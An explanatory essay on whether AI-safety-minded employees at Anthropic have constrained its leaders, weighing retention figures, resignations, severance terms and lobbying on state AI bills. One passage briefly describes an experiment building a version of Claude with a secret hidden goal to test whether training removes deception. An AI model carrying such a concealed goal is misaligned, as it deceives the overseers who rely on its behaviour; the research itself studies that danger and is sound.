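# Whether Anthropic's safety-minded staff have constrained its leadership's decisions

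## Anthropic, its staff and the claim being tested

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude family of models. Seven former employees of OpenAI, now a direct competitor, founded it in 2021, and it listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange in November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an unusual warning to investors in the company's prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Many Anthropic employees share that fear. They include safety staff, who study or reduce the risks, and a good number of capabilities staff, who make the models more powerful.

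Some people who worry about AI take hope from this. They reason that leaders of a frontier company (one whose models are among the most capable at the time) will make more cautious decisions if people who fear the technology fill its technical jobs.

### The claim and what it costs to be wrong

In 2023 the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published a modest version of the idea in *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* The guide said that employees in any job might nudge a company's culture in a "more risk-sensitive direction" and become part of its "conscience". An employee who saw something really harmful happening could organise internal complaints, blow the whistle or resign. But 80,000 Hours doubted that anyone except very senior people would sway many specific decisions. It advised employees to spend almost all their working time on doing their job well, arguing that criticism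 from a high performer carries more weight.

A later edition, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, substantially updated in August 2024), is even less optimistic. It says that speaking up will in many cases make no difference and may backfire, and that a wish to influence the company's decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there. The best-known advice on the subject therefore suggests that staff can have some effect on culture but very little on decisions. The claim about Anthropic is stronger, since it concerns what leaders decide.

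Capabilities staff might succeed where a safety team would not. They may know sooner what a new model can do. Managers can discount a safety researcher's alarm as part of the job, but it is harder to discount the alarm of an engineer who builds the model. The company also badly needs these staff, who are hard to replace, and this gives them some leverage. 80,000 Hours reads the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier companies as a sign that talent is a substantial bottleneck.

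The same jobs also speed up the technology their holders fear. As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours advises against work whose primary effect is to accelerate progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls helping with such research, as a strong default, "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". Someone who joins a capabilities team partly to moderate the company is therefore helping to speed up AI in exchange for a chance to influence the company's decisions. If leadership would have made the same decisions anyway, the company has gained a talented engineer without those decisions becoming more cautious.

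### Why Anthropic is the strongest test

Anthropic began with a quarrel between employees and their leaders at OpenAI. Several former employees told Nolan that the founders left primarily because they thought OpenAI's leadership was not taking safety seriously enough and was not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and OpenAI's Sam Altman played a part. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an account by Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, who found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but also power struggles over the language-model projects and many personal slights over the years. Few companies have founders with so much experience of working for leaders whose judgement on safety they distrust.

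They hired people like themselves. According to Nolan, most early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. Its adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. According to *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay by a critic of the company, prominent figures in AI safety encouraged engineers to apply, while allied billionaires invested.

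Worry about x-risk, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparably final, was the norm among Anthropic's early staff but not universal. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) writes that the company had about forty people when he joined in late 2022. Over lunch, one of them remarked that they were all there because they worried about x-risk. A teammate answered that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. There was an awkward pause, and the subject changed.

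Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and they still describe their work in terms of AI safety. "We exist to make AI safe," the engineer Boris Cherny said in Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropic's Secret Weapon Is Its Cult of Safety* in February 2026. It is less clear how worried they are about the dangers of AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who joined in late 2025 to work on Claude's character, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he also guesses that he is substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the median person at Anthropic, among both leadership and staff.

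People with such fears have a reason beyond pay and interest in the work to build powerful models at Anthropic. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told Vox in 2023 that safety research is "very, very bottlenecked" by the ability to run experiments on frontier models. The company also holds that a careful developer at the frontier pushes its rivals to raise their safety standards, a theory it calls the "race to the top".

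All this makes Anthropic the most favourable case for the claim. It has many employees who fear AI, and its founders share their vocabulary and much of their outlook. If those employees cannot change leadership's decisions, a scattered minority at Meta or Google seems unlikely to do so, and failure at Anthropic would therefore be strong evidence against the claim everywhere. It would not be conclusive, because staff who trust their leaders may object less. Employees under a less sympathetic chief executive might fight harder, even with fewer allies.

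If Anthropic's staff have constrained its leaders, that would be weaker evidence about other companies than a failure would be. Anthropic's leaders may listen to worried engineers because they are worried themselves. The company is also a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, so its leaders can legally put safety ahead of profit to some degree. The same engineers might fail to persuade executives who think the danger is overblown, even with objections that worked at Anthropic.

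### Who takes the decisions

Anthropic's chief executive, co-founders, senior executives and board make its company-wide decisions. Dario Amodei sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president, chairs it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* lists the other five co-founders as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* starts from the ordinary corporate arrangement, in which the board selects and oversees the chief executive and the rest of the top team, who hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic has added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees without a financial stake. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points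 out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to work through the directors it picks. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's safety and risk committee at the time of the filing consisted of two directors from outside the company, Vas Narasimhan of the drug maker Novartis and the former White House official Chris Liddell. The co-founders keep just over half the votes on general shareholder matters, and the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects them largely to run the company indefinitely. Other employees vote only on limited matters.

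Anthropic also has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in 2023, which sets out the safeguards the company applies as its models grow more capable. 80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which drew up comparable frameworks over the following year.

### What counts as constraint

Staff constrain leadership when their objections, or leadership's expectation of objections, lead it to decide differently than it otherwise would have. This includes cases where the objectors persuade a chief executive as well as cases where the chief executive gives in reluctantly. The change can be smaller than a reversal, such as a month's delay or a narrower contract. Leadership may also drop or soften a plan before anyone complains because it expects its engineers to object, which is known as an anticipated reaction. This kind of constraint may be common,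 and it leaves no complaint for an outsider to find.

Consulting staff is weaker than being constrained by them, because leadership can circulate a draft, read every comment and still do what it had planned.

Agreement is easy to mistake for constraint, particularly at Anthropic, where leaders and staff came out of the same small community. If both wanted a slow, careful release from the beginning, the caution comes from their shared belief rather than from staff pressure. At other times, staff object but are convinced by leadership's reasons. They may be right to be convinced, but their objections have not changed the decision.

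An invented case shows the difference. Leadership plans to release a model on 1 June. Sixty engineers sign a memo asking for eight more weeks of testing. The chief executive calls a meeting, takes questions for two hours and explains that a less careful rival will release something similar in July. This reassures some of the engineers. Leadership releases the model on 1 June, after only the tests it had already planned.

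These engineers could express their views, and leadership gave them a better hearing than employees at most companies get. But they did not constrain leadership, because without the memo the company would have released the same model on the same day after the same tests. If leadership had moved the release to 15 June because of the memo, the engineers would have constrained it, though only by two weeks. A delay caused by a shortage of computing power would not be evidence of their influence, even if they welcomed it.

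Vendrov's memoir suggests that leaders can be responsive to criticism without changing their strategy. Anthropic had told him that he could help set its strategy for beneficial deployment, but within weeks he found that leadership had mostly made those decisions already. The company would pursue uses such as automating customer support, to earn revenue, raise money and train bigger models. He describes leaders who were "very responsive to criticism" and so persuasive that he could not win any argument with them. This is one junior employee's recollection of a few months, and colleagues with more standing may have had more influence.

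The claim also requires that staff made leadership's decisions more cautious, not just that they constrained them. Vendrov's teammate who wanted to build cool things might as easily have objected to a delay.

### The evidence, and three ways to read it

Most of what outsiders know about such episodes comes from leakers, former employees or Anthropic, all of whom have an interest in how the story is told. People tend to leak after losing an argument and have little reason to when their objection quietly succeeds, so leaks probably make staff look less influential than they are.

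Former employees often need to justify leaving, and confidentiality limits the evidence they can give. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote on leaving in February 2026 that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The passage quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* includes no decision that anyone could check. Vendrov says he worked from memory and chose emotionally intense moments, partly because he could share those without breaching the spirit of his confidentiality agreements.

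Anthropic gains from looking principled to potential hires and dependable to investors. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic's own filings may understate how much its leaders would sacrifice for safety without pressure from staff.

The evidence isn't good enough to rule out any of three views of the company. The first is that staff constrain leadership. On this view, losing them would hurt the company, they care about the risks, and leadership knows it, so it scales back or delays some plans and drops others before anyone outside leadership hears of them. People who hold this view should be able to point to decisions that changed after staff objected, or that make little sense unless leadership feared an objection.

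The opposing view is that leadership decides and staff go along. Its supporters expect many objections but very few changed decisions. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of the case against Anthropic's leaders. The charges are that they misled people, drifted towards OpenAI's positions and lobbied to weaken regulation that employees of all the major AI companies had publicly supported. If the last charge is accurate, leadership worked against what employees had asked for.

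The remaining view is that Anthropic recruits people who believe in its mission, and that those who think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier will accept a lot to keep it there. Bloomberg Opinion describes staff who profess faith in Amodei and gather twice a month to hear him speak at length. The Week's *Anthropic* repeats a former employee's remark, first published in The Washington Post, that many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power" because they believe they are building AI for the benefit of humanity. If so, open conflict should be rare, and its absence is little evidence of who holds power, because the belief that was supposed to make employees restrain the company also gives them a reason to want it to win.

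## The view that staff hold leadership back

Some people think Anthropic's staff restrain its leaders, which would not require a revolt. Many of the people who build the company's models are afraid of them, know more than chief executive Dario Amodei does about how they work in detail, and could get a job at a rival. He therefore has to explain his plans to his engineers, which makes it harder to pursue plans he would struggle to justify to them.

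Employees talk publicly about their fears about AI. In September 2026 a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and Fortune (2026) reports that two current employees backed some of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is true at Anthropic, the employees with the most standing to object are also the most worried, but leaders may share that worry and need no persuading.

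80,000 Hours hopes that staff can act as a company's conscience. Some outside advocates of joining frontier companies go further, arguing that people who work together tend to converge in their beliefs, so a company where some employees argue well that AI could kill everyone will take the danger more seriously than one where nobody does. But safety-minded employees can also move toward their colleagues' views. Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned against these jobs because colleagues can change your mind for bad reasons, and 80,000 Hours grew more concerned about such work in the year before it revised its guide.

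Worried staff can change a particular decision only if their worry reaches the people making it. That might happen through open argument, leaders' reluctance to defend a plan, the facts that staff report, or the threat that staff will leave.

### Arguing with the chief executive

Anthropic gives its employees many chances to disagree. They keep personal "notebook" channels on Slack, where they post their thoughts and colleagues can reply. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, described people who "just argue with Dario" in the podcast interview behind Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Growth (Anthropic)*. Avasare's job is to win customers, so he has no obvious motive to exaggerate the power of researchers worried about safety, but he does have a motive to make Anthropic sound like a good place to work.

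Amodei gave a similar account of himself on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*). Every two weeks he speaks to the company for an hour from a three- or four-page document, on subjects such as product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. Staff call the talk a Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ. He answers questions, avoids what he calls "corpo speak" and writes to employees through the week in his own Slack channel.

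Argument of this kind could improve decisions. If a plan to release a model early rested on a misreading of a safety test, the engineer who ran the test could say so in an open channel. That would change the decision only if employees heard about the plan before it was final, they could object without fearing for their careers, and Amodei was willing to concede. The accounts suggest that employees can contradict him fairly safely, but they contain less evidence about whether employees hear of plans in time or whether he is willing to concede. Arguments on Slack show that staff have a voice, but showing that they constrain Amodei would require an example of a plan he changed because of such an argument.

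The talks may also change employees' minds more than they change Amodei's. He told the podcast that his work on culture includes "making everyone feel the mission", and an hour every fortnight with a persuasive chief executive is a good way to win over doubters. Vendrov, who argued with Anthropic's leaders when the company was tiny, found that he always lost. Bloomberg Opinion credits the shared mission with removing the friction that slows down bigger companies, and describes staff working "in lockstep". Anthropic said it launched more than 30 products and features in January 2026 alone. Employees can argue with Amodei and still ship his products, but that pace suggests their arguments don't often stop things.

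Size also matters, because a staff of more than 5,000 cannot all argue with the chief executive over lunch, as a staff of forty could. The messages he reads most carefully probably come from senior people he already trusts.

### Decisions that are awkward to defend

Staff may have more effect on plans they never get to argue about. Amodei says he is frank with employees in order to gain "a reputation of telling the company the truth", which he could easily lose. Suppose a government offers Anthropic a large contract for a use of Claude that many of the company's engineers would find repugnant. Amodei could accept the contract and defend it at his next talk, but if he expects the defence to go badly, he may turn the contract down before anyone outside leadership hears of it.

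The prospect of staff anger restrains Amodei only if staff would eventually find out about the contract, he doubts he could persuade them to accept it, and he cares more about avoiding their anger than about the money. The best evidence that he cares is his estimate that he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture. He would be unlikely to do that if he thought employees' goodwill was worth little.

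But the time may also leave him freer to act. Employees who have heard him admit to problems for years may give him the benefit of the doubt when he does something they dislike, so he could make decisions that would cause uproar under a more secretive executive.

People who think staff hold leadership back will struggle to give examples. Amodei has listed safety decisions that cost Anthropic money, but he may have wanted to make them even without pressure from staff.

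### The people who know what the model can do

Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that Anthropic is now too big for Amodei to have a say in all its technical and product choices. He has to rely on others to tell him what a new model can do, how it behaved in tests and how sure they are of the results. The people who run those tests have some choice over what to measure and how alarming to make the summary. If a worried researcher looks harder for dangerous behaviour than an unworried one would, leadership sees results it would otherwise have missed.

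Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gives several reasons for a careful company to be at the frontier in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Such a company can gather crucial data about what advanced AI can do, develop cheap safety measures for others to adopt, and try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory. He is describing benefits to the whole industry, but Anthropic's own leaders get the data first.

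A bad test result will delay a release only if leaders have promised to stop at such a result and mean to keep the promise, or if it worries them enough to stop anyway. Few people are better placed than Hubinger to judge Anthropic's progress on alignment. He says publicly that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) and is not clearly on track to get one. Anthropic continues to build more capable models, and Hubinger was still working there when he wrote this.

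It is also debatable whether staff constrain leaders by giving them facts. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model gives useful help with building a biological weapon, and leaders, glad of the warning, delay the release. Her work changed their decision, but she informed them without having to object. She would have constrained them if they had still wanted to release the model and had backed down because she refused to approve it.

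### Who leaves and who stays

Employees' arguments and warnings carry more weight when they can quit. The best-known figures on how many leave Anthropic come from SignalFire, an investor. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) found that 80% of the Anthropic employees in its sample were still at the company two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. For DeepMind, the figure was nearly eleven times.

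SignalFire is a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, and its figures come from a platform that it also uses to help those companies hire. For retention it relied on public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and do not always keep up to date. It does not say how many employees the 80% is based on. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, those employees joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic was small then, so a handful of people could account for the two-point gap with DeepMind. The early employees also came largely from the AI safety community, so their loyalty is a poor guide to that of the thousands who have joined since.

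Fortune (2025) and The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, repeat SignalFire's numbers, so they are not separate confirmation. SignalFire's next edition, the *State of Talent Report* (2026), has no new retention figure for Anthropic.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more recent analysis by Zeki Data, a British data company, of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki left out managers, executives and non-technical staff, and it may have missed some people because it relied on public information, which it compiled in August 2026. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people into these jobs for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, a quarter went to Anthropic, more than went anywhere else.

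The ratio of 22 to 1 makes Anthropic's staff look more loyal than they are, because it depends on hiring as well as departures. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose ten. If one hires 220 people and the other hires 20, their ratios are 22 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though both lost the same share of their researchers. By Zeki's count, Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year since 2022. A team of 100 that grew at that rate and hired 22 people for every one who left would lose about seven in a year.

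Seven percent is still a low rate of departure, but it does not show why people stay. They may stay because leadership gives way to them, because they agree with what it does, or because they are waiting for their shares to make them rich.

### Whether a threat to leave would work

When Meta tried to recruit Anthropic's staff in 2025, its leaders promised to move away from open-source AI, which anyone can use and alter and which Anthropic staff considered dangerous, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Meta evidently believed that these researchers had chosen their employer partly on safety. TechRepublic reports that Amodei would not match Meta's pay offers, so the risk of losing people over money did not sway him. He might respond differently if staff threatened to leave over safety, because they would be leaving for the sake of the mission, which is usually his best argument for staying.

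He could probably absorb ten resignations. AI researchers do sometimes leave in groups. Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to start a company. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work there on predicting protein structures, moved to Anthropic in June, and two colleagues soon followed. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that four co-founders left Thinking Machines, an AI start-up, within a year. But these people mostly left for work they wanted to do, and it is harder to get colleagues to leave together in protest. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with him but kept their jobs.

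DeepMind's experience also suggests that a company can lose many people without changing course. Current and former staff told Nolan that the push to sell Gemini models had displaced the open-ended research they came for. In 2025 DeepMind also tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Its ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in 2023 to about 2 to 1 in 2026, yet Nolan reports no retreat on either policy. This is an imperfect test of whether departures alone can change a company's policy, since many of the leavers were also drawn by cash and shares elsewhere and they did not make a joint demand.

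Anthropic can also find replacements more easily than most. The Pragmatic Engineer lists it among the three AI laboratories most in demand with job candidates, and Anthropic hires from Google, Meta, Stripe and Microsoft. It would struggle to replace only the relatively few people who know how to train a frontier model. Employees in other jobs are more numerous and have less leverage. SignalFire finds that in sales, marketing and design, frontier laboratories now look much like large technology companies. Anthropic may also come to depend less on its scarce researchers as AI takes over more of the work. It already uses Claude to automate some of the experiments that Avasare's growth team runs.

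People who defend taking capabilities jobs often argue that someone else would do the job almost as well, so taking it does little harm. If that is true, quitting is not much of a threat to the company. 80,000 Hours doubts the argument, because the person who gets an offer is probably better than the next candidate. In that case quitting would hurt the company, but each year that person spent in the job also sped up AI more than the argument assumes.

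Even an irreplaceable employee may not want to leave Anthropic. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says that if Anthropic announced it would slow down, competitors who do not believe in the risks would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit people who want to win. An engineer who accepts this reasoning will worry that her own departure would help the same competitors. Joining one of them would hurt Anthropic most, but a safety-minded engineer would be very reluctant to do that.

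She could instead join a government institute or a non-profit and stop building powerful models altogether. That threat is easier for her to carry out, but Anthropic would lose less by ignoring it, because its rivals would not gain her work. Leadership would have most to fear from a group of researchers who are hard to replace and willing to leave the industry together. Retention figures cannot show whether Anthropic has such a group, because its members would look the same as loyal employees until they left.

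## The view that leadership decides and staff go along

Some critics think Anthropic's leaders make the same decisions they would have made without pressure from staff, and that staff accept the explanation afterwards. Mikhail Samin, who writes about the company on AI safety forums, tells its employees to stop deferring to Dario Amodei on politics and think for themselves. In November 2025 he laid out his evidence in a long essay that called Anthropic untrustworthy. He believes leadership has to appear to share its employees' values to keep their talent and loyalty, and that nobody can tell what it would do when those values mattered most.

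If leaders keep up appearances for their engineers, the engineers have some effect on them. But a carefully worded letter or a good answer at a staff meeting may satisfy worried employees without changing the policy.

### What the critic can document

Some of the essay's examples rest on public documents or named witnesses. Anthropic had offered severance agreements that barred people from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. OpenAI abandoned similar terms after they became public in May 2024. Anthropic announced a change to its own terms that July, only after an outsider, Oliver Habryka, had described them publicly. Co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote that the company had recently been removing the terms because their routine use conflicted with its mission. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on whether people could mention them. Neel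 Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had very explicitly forbidden this. Anyone who signed such an agreement therefore could not warn colleagues who stayed.

The essay also covers Anthropic's lobbying. Co-founder Jack Clark wrote that fines under New York's RAISE Act, a frontier-model safety bill, posed "a real risk to smaller companies". The bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, which excludes small companies. On SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required frontier developers to write and follow safety plans, Anthropic asked legislators to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes and to drop provisions for enforcement before any harm occurred. By the critic's count, legislators met five of the company's requests in full and three in part, and refused one. Anthropic's final letter acknowledged benefits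 in the bill but did not formally support it.

Amodei's private assurances are less clear. The investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern each got the impression from talking to him that Anthropic would not release models that advanced the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and said the model pushed the boundaries of AI capabilities. Two separate recollections make a misunderstanding less likely, but Amodei may have been describing a plan rather than making a promise.

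Someone later raised Moskovitz's account with several Anthropic employees at a happy hour. Some of them said that this had been a priority at the time but never an explicit commitment. The group agreed that it was a bit weird, and the conversation moved on. Critics of Anthropic's staff would expect this reaction, but one conversation is weak evidence about a company of thousands.

### Claims from unnamed sources

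The essay's most important claim about staff power comes from unnamed sources. They told its author that leadership at first tried to convince employees that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that Anthropic should push only for federal legislation. Staff pushed back, and the company then softened its opposition to SB 1047. He concludes that Anthropic behaved better than other AI companies on the bill only because of internal pressure.

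If he is right, employees constrained leadership, and one of the company's harshest critics has given a good example against the view that staff go along. In the comments, a defender of Anthropic denied both that the company had tried to kill the bill and that internal pressure explained its conduct. He wrote that whether it had watered down the bill was "complicated", because it had proposed a weaker version with a better chance of becoming law. Neither he nor the critic offers an internal message or a date that would settle the matter.

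The critic also suspects that part of the concession was for show. In Sacramento, support for a bill should be stated in the letter's subject line. Anthropic put its position there in its earlier letter but not in the final one. He thinks this let the company tell partners such as Amazon that it had not supported the bill, while employees believed that it had. The omission is easy to check, but the motive is his inference.

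Unnamed sources also told the critic that Anthropic's representatives had privately opposed legally requiring companies in Europe to adopt scaling policies, and that Clark had urged a congressman to override state AI laws. People familiar with leadership's thinking said that the wording of the Responsible Scaling Policy was irrelevant to its decisions. That would explain why leaders felt free to drop a commitment to plan for a pause in training. The critic says he withheld names to protect people and that he saw supporting documents in some cases. Outsiders cannot check most of this, so these claims should count for much less than the letters and the severance agreements.

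### How employees and others replied

An employee on Anthropic's alignment team replied that he had a lot of non-public information pointing in "very different directions". He accepted some of the facts but strongly disagreed with how the essay framed them. He also said he keeps written "redlines" that would make him quit in protest. Writing down such limits in advance is a sensible defence against being gradually persuaded to drop them. But he keeps them private, so nobody else can tell how much leadership could do before it crossed one.

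Drake Thomas, who worked on Anthropic's pretraining team as of October 2024, found it "extremely implausible" that leaders were conspiring to deceive their employees while chasing profit, because too many of his colleagues had already quit OpenAI in protest at that sort of conduct. He was more worried that well-intentioned leaders might hold biased beliefs, or report events selectively without feeling that they were deceiving anyone. The essay's author replied that this worry was closer to his own view than the idea of a conspiracy was.

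Staff may find sincere leaders harder to resist than dishonest ones. An engineer who catches her boss lying knows to discount what he tells her. If he honestly believes a convenient argument, she has to find the flaw in it herself, often with less information than he has.

Another commenter agreed that many employees trust leadership too much but doubted that more pressure from them would help, because an employee would have to study a state bill for a long time to second-guess leaders on it, and most worried employees spend most of their time on their jobs. He also thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier, so staff who resisted would have made things worse. On his view, staff can be right to go along, but their doing so would not show that they make leadership more careful.

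One reader pointed out that employees' contentment doesn't show whether leadership is still pursuing the mission. Staff accept leadership's explanations for these incidents, but leadership has probably given them a sensible one each time, and would have done so even if it were no longer pursuing the mission.

### People who left

Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research, joined the company in 2023 and resigned in February 2026. He worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on why chatbots flatter their users. He wrote in his resignation letter that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, calls the letter "painfully devoid of specifics" and observes that such letters often advertise the person leaving.

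Sharma planned to study poetry, so he does not seem to have been advertising a new company, but he did not clearly accuse his bosses either. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* quotes him saying he had seen how hard it is to live by one's values, in himself, in the organisation and in wider society. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* reports that he was proud of his work and felt he had achieved all he had hoped to at Anthropic. A safety manager who usually won his arguments would probably have written a different letter. Still, the letter is so vague that it is better evidence of the mood at Anthropic than of who holds power there.

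Joe Benton called for more transparency and independent safeguards in September 2026, soon after Jacob Coxon resigned, according to the New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026). Benton used to manage the Scalable Oversight team, which studies how people can supervise very capable AI. Presumably he did not think worried employees were a sufficient safeguard on their own.

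Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher who had left Anthropic about three months earlier, published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December 2026. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026), following Business Insider's account, reports that he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic made the world better. He thinks the company keeps advancing the frontier of AI largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead. He worries that this gives it an institutional incentive to think badly of its rivals' intentions, especially those of OpenAI and Sam Altman.

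Zarkesh includes himself in the criticism. While at Anthropic, he described its culture as a "hive mind" but did not see that its distrust might be turning potential partners into enemies. He feared OpenAI because he thought it was careless about some risks, and he now believes he was also prejudiced against Altman. He complains that Amodei dismissed an important OpenAI safety disclosure in a single sentence. He may have meant OpenAI's newly published figures on pretraining progress. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI asked other companies to publish theirs too and proposed using the figures to pace AI development.

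He also praises Anthropic's research, its work with politicians on regulation and the sacrifices it has made for safety, and he describes Amodei as a leader who cares about his staff. That makes him a more credible witness than someone with nothing good to say. His account suggests that staff went along largely because they shared leadership's belief about rivals, so leadership had no need to overrule anyone.

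### The argument from staying at the frontier

Staff who are neither foolish nor afraid could go along with leadership by reasoning correctly from what they already believe. They accept that a careful company has to be at the frontier, and staying there takes money, speed and flexibility. Accepting an unwelcome investor or shortening a round of testing then looks necessary for something they want.

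The belief that a careful company has to be at the frontier rests partly on the needs of research. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes how Evan Hubinger set out in 2023 to build a version of Claude that secretly aimed to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception. An experiment like this needs a capable model, but not necessarily the best one. An early account of Anthropic's plans described doing safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art", without racing ahead.

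Employees need a further reason to justify leading the field, and they usually cite the race to the top. OpenAI and Google DeepMind drew up safety policies after Anthropic did, which is some evidence for it, but a policy is easier to copy than a delay. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's example has less influence on companies with which it has no relationship of trust. If he is right, distrust of rivals gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead but also makes its lead less useful.

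Frontier models are expensive, so the company does need money. How fast it needs to move depends on what its rivals would do if it slowed down. The AI Impacts blog distinguishes a true race, in which going fast is the best move even for a selfish player, from a situation in which many people happen to be going fast. Companies that mistake the latter for a true race will impose large risks on other people and give up on coordination too early. Anthropic's staff may be right that their competitors would not slow down, but they hear about those competitors largely from colleagues and leaders who share their distrust. Zarkesh changed his mind about Altman only after he had left.

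Even if staff are right about all this, they can go wrong by judging each concession separately. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% if Anthropic stays at the frontier and 25% if it falls behind. Leadership proposes a concession that would add one percentage point to the risk, and says that refusing it would mean falling behind. She accepts, because one point is less than five. Over the next two years she accepts five more such concessions for the same reason. The risk is now 26%, higher than if Anthropic had fallen behind at the start. Nobody lied to her, and each decision was reasonable when she made it. To avoid the mistake, she would have had to ask at the start how many more concessions were likely to follow.

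This example assumes that the concessions were necessary and that their harms add up. If Anthropic could have refused some of them and still stayed at the frontier, she should have objected much sooner. If some of them made AI safer, perhaps by paying for research, she may have been right to accept them all.

### Whether persuaded staff have been captured

Employees may agree with leadership because its arguments are good, not because they have fallen under its control. People who join a company learn things that outsiders do not know, which ought to remove some of their objections. Employees who disagree are not necessarily independent, and former employees have influences of their own. Zarkesh says that talking to hundreds of people in AI and the media after he left made him surer that leaving was right, but a person who has just quit has reasons to want reassurance about the decision.

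Persuasion is more worrying when no evidence could lead staff to the opposite conclusion. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it should act as though AI might prove very hard to make safe until it had sufficient evidence otherwise, and that it would sound the alarm if AI did prove that hard. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be impossible to control. The critic wants to know what finding would change the company's course, and has seen no public answer. Employees who could name such a finding, and had persuaded leadership to commit to acting on it, would be in a much stronger position than those who wait to hear why the latest result is acceptable.

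In an older forum discussion, one participant guessed that most people at Anthropic would be happy to stop if leadership told them to. That is reassuring about how seriously they take the danger, but it also suggests that they would wait for leadership to decide.

### Lending the company a good name

Some critics make the harsher charge that worried employees give Anthropic a reputation it has not earned. Samin says OpenAI once attracted a lot of talent through its non-profit structure, and accuses Anthropic of doing the same with its public talk of safety. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that the employees' fears are genuine but objects to what the company does with them. Quoted in Albergotti (2025), *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he accuses Anthropic of "tractability washing", or making a problem that may be unsolvable look manageable. If people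 who believe AI could kill everyone are willing to build it, he argues, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

If Shapira is right, a worried engineer who joins a capabilities team does harm in two ways. She speeds up the technology, and because her fears are known, she reassures the public that someone responsible is in charge. A cynic would not have that effect, so her sincerity makes the second harm worse.

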